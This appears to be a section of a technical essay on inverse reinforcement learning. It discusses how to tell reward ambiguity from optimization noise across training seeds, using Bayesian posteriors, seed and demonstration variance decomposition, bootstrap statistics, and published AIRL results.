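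A flat training curve doesn't prove convergence either. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning can settle on a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic sign. Rawat and Rust explain how errors can stay hidden. Value estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, under the best action. Adding a constant C to every correct value violates this equation by only (1 − γ)C, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 100 violate the equation by only 1. A constant shift doesn't change which action ranks highest, but an error that varies slowly from state to state can, and it is almost as hard to detect.

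An exact solver avoids this problem. Policy iteration, a standard method, alternates between computing a policy's exact values and improving the policy. The number of operations per round grows with the cube of the number of states, so a grid of 100 cells takes roughly a million, which is trivial for a computer.

Ambiguity remains even when the optimization problem is solved exactly. In the 100-cell grid, 100 of the reward's 400 dimensions have no effect on the likelihood, so the gradient is zero along them. If the reward is a table and training uses plain gradient descent, the part of the reward along those dimensions, called shaping, never changes from its random starting value. Two fully converged runs therefore differ only by the difference in shaping between their starting tables. A small penalty on the size of the reward would shrink the shaping to zero, which selects by convention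 one of the rewards that fit the data equally well.

With a neural network, the seed can matter even when the optimization is exact. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so a formula gives the best second layer. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary data, but the functions they compute are nearly as different as that error allows.

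Researchers can also search for ambiguity directly. *Predicting is not Understanding* derives an algorithm for learning a set of models that fit the data but predict differently elsewhere. An IRL version would train a second reward to fit the demonstrations as well as the first but differ from it as much as possible. Finding such a reward would prove ambiguity even if ordinary seeds agree, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it, because the search may have been poor.

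Finding the stage of training where the variation enters can also help. Kim and colleagues did this for their estimates of planning depth, though not for the reward. On the crossing task, they froze the trained policies and refitted only the small network that mixes them, using new starting weights. Participants' rankings on the two depth measures correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 between refits, but at only 0.57 and 0.71 between two complete training runs. Most of the variation therefore came from the adversarial training rather than the final fit.

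### A Bayesian posterior as a yardstick

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of returning just one. It starts with a prior p(r), which describes how plausible each reward is before any data, and updates it with the likelihood of the demonstrations:

p(r | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | r) · p(r)

The width of this posterior measures how much uncertainty about the reward remains after seeing the demonstrations, given the prior and the assumed model of the expert. Researchers can compare the average distance between pairs of rewards drawn from the posterior with the average distance between rewards learned in different runs. If the learned rewards are much further apart, optimization noise is the likely cause. If they are closer together, the runs probably share a bias and reach only some of the plausible rewards.

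The posterior's spread is least reliable as a measure of ambiguity where ambiguity is greatest. When the demonstrations carry no information about a state's reward, the posterior there is the same as the prior. For a locked room that the expert never enters, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 also raises the posterior's from 1 to 10. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) acknowledges that a poor prior can bias the result, both in Bayesian IRL and in its own method.

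They tested both on a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, one of which gave a random reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The ten demonstrations came from a cautious expert who chose the more reliable goal nine times. Bayesian IRL recovered the average rewards reasonably well, but it also gave high rewards to a corner with no goal and did not capture the variance of the random goal.

The missing variance is a weakness for Wu and colleagues' purpose, but not for a yardstick. An ordinary Bayesian posterior describes uncertainty about a fixed reward. That uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, while randomness in the reward itself does not. Wu and colleagues learn a distribution for each reward and interpret its width as that randomness. But they fit the distribution as an approximate posterior, with a penalty for departing from the prior, so its width may reflect both randomness and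 uncertainty.

Computing a posterior also involves chance. Sampling methods can get stuck near their starting point, and the common variational approximations, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, tend to be too narrow. An estimate this narrow makes ordinary ambiguity look like noise. The calculation therefore needs to be repeated several times before other runs can be judged against its result.

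### Separating seeds from demonstrations

Another way to divide the spread is to vary the seeds and the demonstrations in the same experiment. The researcher creates several resampled sets of demonstrations, drawing whole trajectories, and trains every seed on every set. After canonicalizing the rewards and scaling them to a variance of 1, one can write the reward from set i and seed j as

R_ij = R̄ + d_i + s_j + e_ij

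R̄ is the overall average, d_i the effect of the demonstrations and s_j any effect that a seed has on every set. The remainder e_ij belongs to one combination of seed and set. If these effects are independent with variances σ_d², σ_s² and σ_e², the average squared Pearson distances are:

| Pair of runs | Average D² |
|---|---|
| Same demonstrations, different seeds | (σ_s² + σ_e²)/2 |
| Different demonstrations, same seed | (σ_d² + σ_e²)/2 |
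| Both different | (σ_d² + σ_s² + σ_e²)/2 |

The calculation uses squared distances because variances add up and distances do not.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that rewards from runs that differ only in seed correlate at 0.80 on average, a squared distance of 0.10, and that rewards from runs that differ in both seed and demonstrations correlate at 0.70, a squared distance of 0.15. Seeds then account for two thirds of the squared distance (0.10 of 0.15), and demonstrations for the other third.

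Suppose also that runs with the same seed but different demonstrations correlate at 0.72, a squared distance of 0.14. Then only 0.01 of the 0.10 comes from effects that a seed has on every demonstration set. The other 0.09 comes from particular combinations of seed and demonstration set, so looking for a "good" seed to reuse on new data would be pointless.

Averaging rewards over many seeds would remove the variation due to seeds. The averages from two sets of demonstrations would then correlate at 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88. More seeds could not raise the correlation, because the remaining difference comes from the demonstrations.

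The seed share can include ambiguity as well as optimization noise, so splitting the spread into seed and data shares does not separate the two. Suppose every run in the example had reached the best possible fit. There would be no optimization noise, yet runs with different seeds could still reach different rewards in the feasible set, correlated at 0.80. The whole seed share would then be ambiguity. The data share covers only the effect of having one limited sample instead of another. Ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data appears in the seed share, or in neither share if the network's design leads every run to the same reward.

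The researcher can divide the seed share further by converting all the rewards to one convention and comparing them again. If the squared distance between runs on the same demonstrations fell from 0.10 to 0.03, most of the seed share would have come from runs producing different rewards that explain the same policy. The remaining 0.03 would reflect differences between the policies. This split is approximate because the conversion also changes the variance of each reward, and therefore the scale of the distances.

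The resampling method also affects the measured variance. Splitting the demonstrations into two halves is simple, but it gives each run only half the data, which doubles the data variance if squared error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Drawing a full-sized sample with replacement avoids this, though each sample leaves out about 37% of the trajectories and repeats others.

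### How far a few runs can go

Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten comparisons are not independent. Suppose four runs correlate with each other at 0.9 and the fifth correlates with each of them at only 0.4. The average over all pairs is 0.70, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement among all five runs. Papers should therefore report all ten correlations, not just their mean.

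The estimated squared distance between runs can be very uncertain. If the five runs differ along only one dimension, their ten squared distances contain no more information than the variance of five numbers. If those numbers are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. The interval is narrower when the runs differ in many independent ways.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined the same problem for policy scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller groups of runs to see how much the published summaries would vary. They concluded that 50 to 100 runs were necessary for the median score across games, far more than most projects can do.

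"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the runs within each task and recalculates the result. With only three runs, the paper's intervals were too narrow.

A bootstrap of the distances between rewards should resample runs, not pairs of runs. A resample can contain the same run twice, and the distance between a run and its copy is zero. With five runs, an average of one pair in five consists of a run and its copy, so the estimated distance comes out 20% too low on average unless the program excludes these pairs.

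A small set of runs can also miss rare failures. If one run in ten fails, five runs have a 59% chance of including no failure, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that variance is low. In one of its examples, a confidence interval that makes few assumptions needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between two algorithms. The percentile bootstrap needed only 30, but it fails with too few runs.

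Comparisons between methods should include seed variance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds it as a separate term when comparing medical-imaging models, so more evidence is needed to conclude that one model is better.

Runs with the same seed can also differ. In Kim and colleagues' crossing task, for example, the seed does not fix the episode order. Repeating a few combinations of seed and demonstrations would show how much of e_ij comes from this variation.

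### What the published results suggest

Kim and colleagues' study suits these tests well because it directly compares rewards learned from the same demonstrations. The first evidence for noise is the fit, which the table gives as the average negative log-likelihood per action on held-out episodes (lower is better). Choosing among the five actions at random would score 1.61.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
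|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| SC-AIRL | 1.55 to 1.59 | 1.44 to 1.58 |
| Standard AIRL | 14.9 to 16.8 | 4.39 to 4.46 |

Standard AIRL's policies fit the participants' actions much worse than random guessing, even though their most likely action was right more than half the time. They must often have assigned almost all the probability to an action that the participant did not take. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because in the one run with published training scores, standard AIRL scored 14.2 on its own training episodes, compared with 0.74 for behavioural cloning (lower is better). These runs are far from the best fit to the demonstrations, so the test for ambiguity doesn't really apply to them.

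However, the likelihood measures the generator, which was also optimized for the fixed reward at the end of each episode, so a bad generator doesn't prove that the learned reward is bad. SC-AIRL fit better, so if poor fit were the main cause of the spread, its rewards should agree much better between seeds. On the crossing task they agreed less, at 0.80 compared with 0.85. Mixing four policies doesn't explain SC-AIRL's better fit, since one of the four scored 2.1 by itself.

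SC-AIRL has no shaping term, so in the ideal case its rewards for the actions within a state are fully determined. That again seems to favour optimization noise, but the data are limited. A typical participant contributed about 4,500 training states on the crossing task, each described by 113 numbers and paired with a single observed action. The comparison covers all five actions, so most of the rewards compared are for actions the participant did not take in that state. Many different estimates of the action probabilities could fit the demonstrations almost equally well. Ambiguity and optimization noise probably both contribute to the spread, and the published figures do not show which contributes more.

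In PointMaze, the generators matched the expert and the demonstrations were plentiful, yet the rewards were poor. Ambiguity is an obvious explanation for the action-dependent reward, but a less convincing one for the state-only reward, which the demonstrations should determine up to a constant if the theory's conditions hold. The large differences in return between the five runs also suggest optimization noise in at least some of them.

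The improvement from loop-free IRL could support either explanation. Chen and colleagues removed the adversarial loop, which should reduce noise, but they also added a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards, which reduces ambiguity.

The GenPQR experiments better separate the effect of changing the convention for choosing among equivalent rewards from the effect of improving the policy estimate, although they measure distance from the true reward, not spread between runs. In the environment tested, changing the convention raised the correlation with the true reward much more than improving the policy estimate did.

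McKinney and colleagues' gridworld is probably the clearest published case of ambiguity, where the data allow several rewards and the seed determines which one is learned, because the original policies' scores did not indicate which rewards would later fail. However, those rewards were learned from preferences, and policy scores do not show whether the networks fitted the preference data equally well.

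Kim and colleagues plan to release their trained networks, which would allow two of the tests without any new training. The first is to subtract each state's average reward over actions and correlate the SC-AIRL runs again. If the correlation rises well above 0.80, much of the spread came from which states the generators visited, not from disagreement about actions. The second is to correlate the standard AIRL runs using the full discriminator scores f instead of g alone, which would show how much of their disagreement comes from shaping. Separating the effect of seeds from that of demonstrations would take far more computing. Running five seeds on each of five resampled demonstration sets means 25 runs per participant, and at up to 75 hours per run, SC-AIRL could need 1,875 hours for each participant.
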